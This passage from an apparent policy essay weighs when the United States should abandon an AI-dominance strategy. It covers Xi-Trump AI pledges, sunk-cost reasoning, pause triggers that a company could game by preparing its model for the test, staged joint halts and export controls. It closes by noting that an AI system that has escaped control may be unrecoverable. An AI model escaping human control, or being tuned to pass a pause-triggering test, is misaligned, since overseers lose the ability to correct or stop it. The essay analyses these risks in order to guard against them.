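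The Chinese account gives the pledge some support. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control and for the two countries to coordinate against its risks. It also reports that China objected to the restrictions on remote access to chips that the US Commerce Department had issued three days before the meeting. Bessent said that the American lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

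These steps would help if the non-interference premise failed, because they could stop an accident from turning into a conflict. They would help much less if the lead or control premise failed, since neither country has agreed to stop anything or to let the other check. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most the relationship allows. By early December, there was little public sign that the incident channel was working.

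### Deciding that a premise has failed

The people who know most about a national project usually also have the most to lose if it ends. Sullivan and Feldman would have the intelligence agencies track the evidence and the National Security Council test policy against it. That is better than leaving the judgement to the project's leaders, but the Air Force's missile forecasts show that an agency's estimates can reflect its interest in a larger budget.

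A government could let independent evaluators order a short stop when an AI system crosses a danger point, and require the president to give Congress written reasons before work resumes. The president would still make the final decision, but the project would no longer continue by default.

Past spending makes a change of course harder than it should be. Suppose a government has spent $500 billion on a project that needs another $200 billion. If the project now has a 10% chance of producing a benefit worth $1 trillion, the expected benefit is $100 billion. That is less than the remaining cost, so the government should stop. The first $500 billion is gone either way. Officials who promised victory may still prefer to spend the rest, because stopping would prove them wrong at once, while continuing would leave a chance of success. Planning other uses for the data centres from the beginning,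 such as safety research or public services, would help a change of course look less like a total loss.

Signposts with clear thresholds are easy to apply but also easy to manipulate. A company can prepare its model for the test that would trigger a pause. A rival can release a weak model to make the leader relax, or announce an impressive one to make it panic. Requiring agreement between several measures can reduce errors. Suppose each of three independent measures raises a false alarm 10% of the time and detects a real failure 80% of the time. If the government acts only when at least two indicate a failure, false alarms fall to about 3% and detection rises to about 90%. The improvement is smaller if one company can manipulate all three, so at least one measure should come from private tests or physical evidence such as chip deliveries.

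A rival might also exploit the leader's change of course. The leader can limit this danger by slowing down in steps. For example, it might suspend its largest training runs for 30 days and extend the suspension only if inspectors confirmed that the rival had done the same. If the rival cheated, the leader would lose a sixth of a six-month lead but all of a one-month lead. This is another reason to negotiate while the lead is still longer than the pause.

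Export controls complicate this bargaining. If Washington kept them during a joint halt, they would protect it against cheating, but Beijing would see the halt as leaving China permanently short of chips. If Washington lifted them first, China could use the halt to catch up. Relaxing the controls gradually in exchange for inspections would avoid both problems, though it would need more trust than the two governments showed in November.

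### The case against an early retreat

Supporters of dominance argue that giving it up too soon could be a larger mistake than pursuing it for too long. Evidence that a premise has failed will usually be uncertain, and a country that wrongly slows down may not get its lead back. Researchers would leave, investors would move their money and the rival would gain confidence.

Anthropic adds that a lead makes an agreement more likely. It compares two scenarios for 2028 and expects a better chance of working with China on safety if the United States has defended its advantage in compute than if China has caught up. McGuire similarly thinks cooperation is harder while China is close enough to believe it can catch up. But Anthropic has a commercial interest in tighter controls, which would protect the models it sells from Chinese competition. There is also a counterexample, since the United States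 did not win Soviet agreement even when it had a nuclear monopoly.

How much evidence a government should demand depends on which error would be worse. Let *q* be the chance that the premise has really failed, *C* the harm from continuing if it has, and *R* the harm from retreating if it has not. Changing course is better when

*q* > *R* / (*R* + *C*)

If a mistaken retreat would be three times as harmful as a mistaken decision to continue, the government should wait until it is 75% sure the premise has failed before retreating. If a mistaken decision to continue would be nine times as harmful as a mistaken retreat, a 10% chance that the premise has failed is enough to justify retreating.

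This makes the supporters' argument strongest for the lead, widening and rivalry premises. A government that treats one poor test result as proof that it has lost its lead could give up a real advantage, and it can usually wait a few months for a second result. The argument is much weaker for the control premise. A country that stops unnecessarily for three months can start again, and will still be ahead if its lead was longer than that, but it may have no way to recover a system that has escaped.
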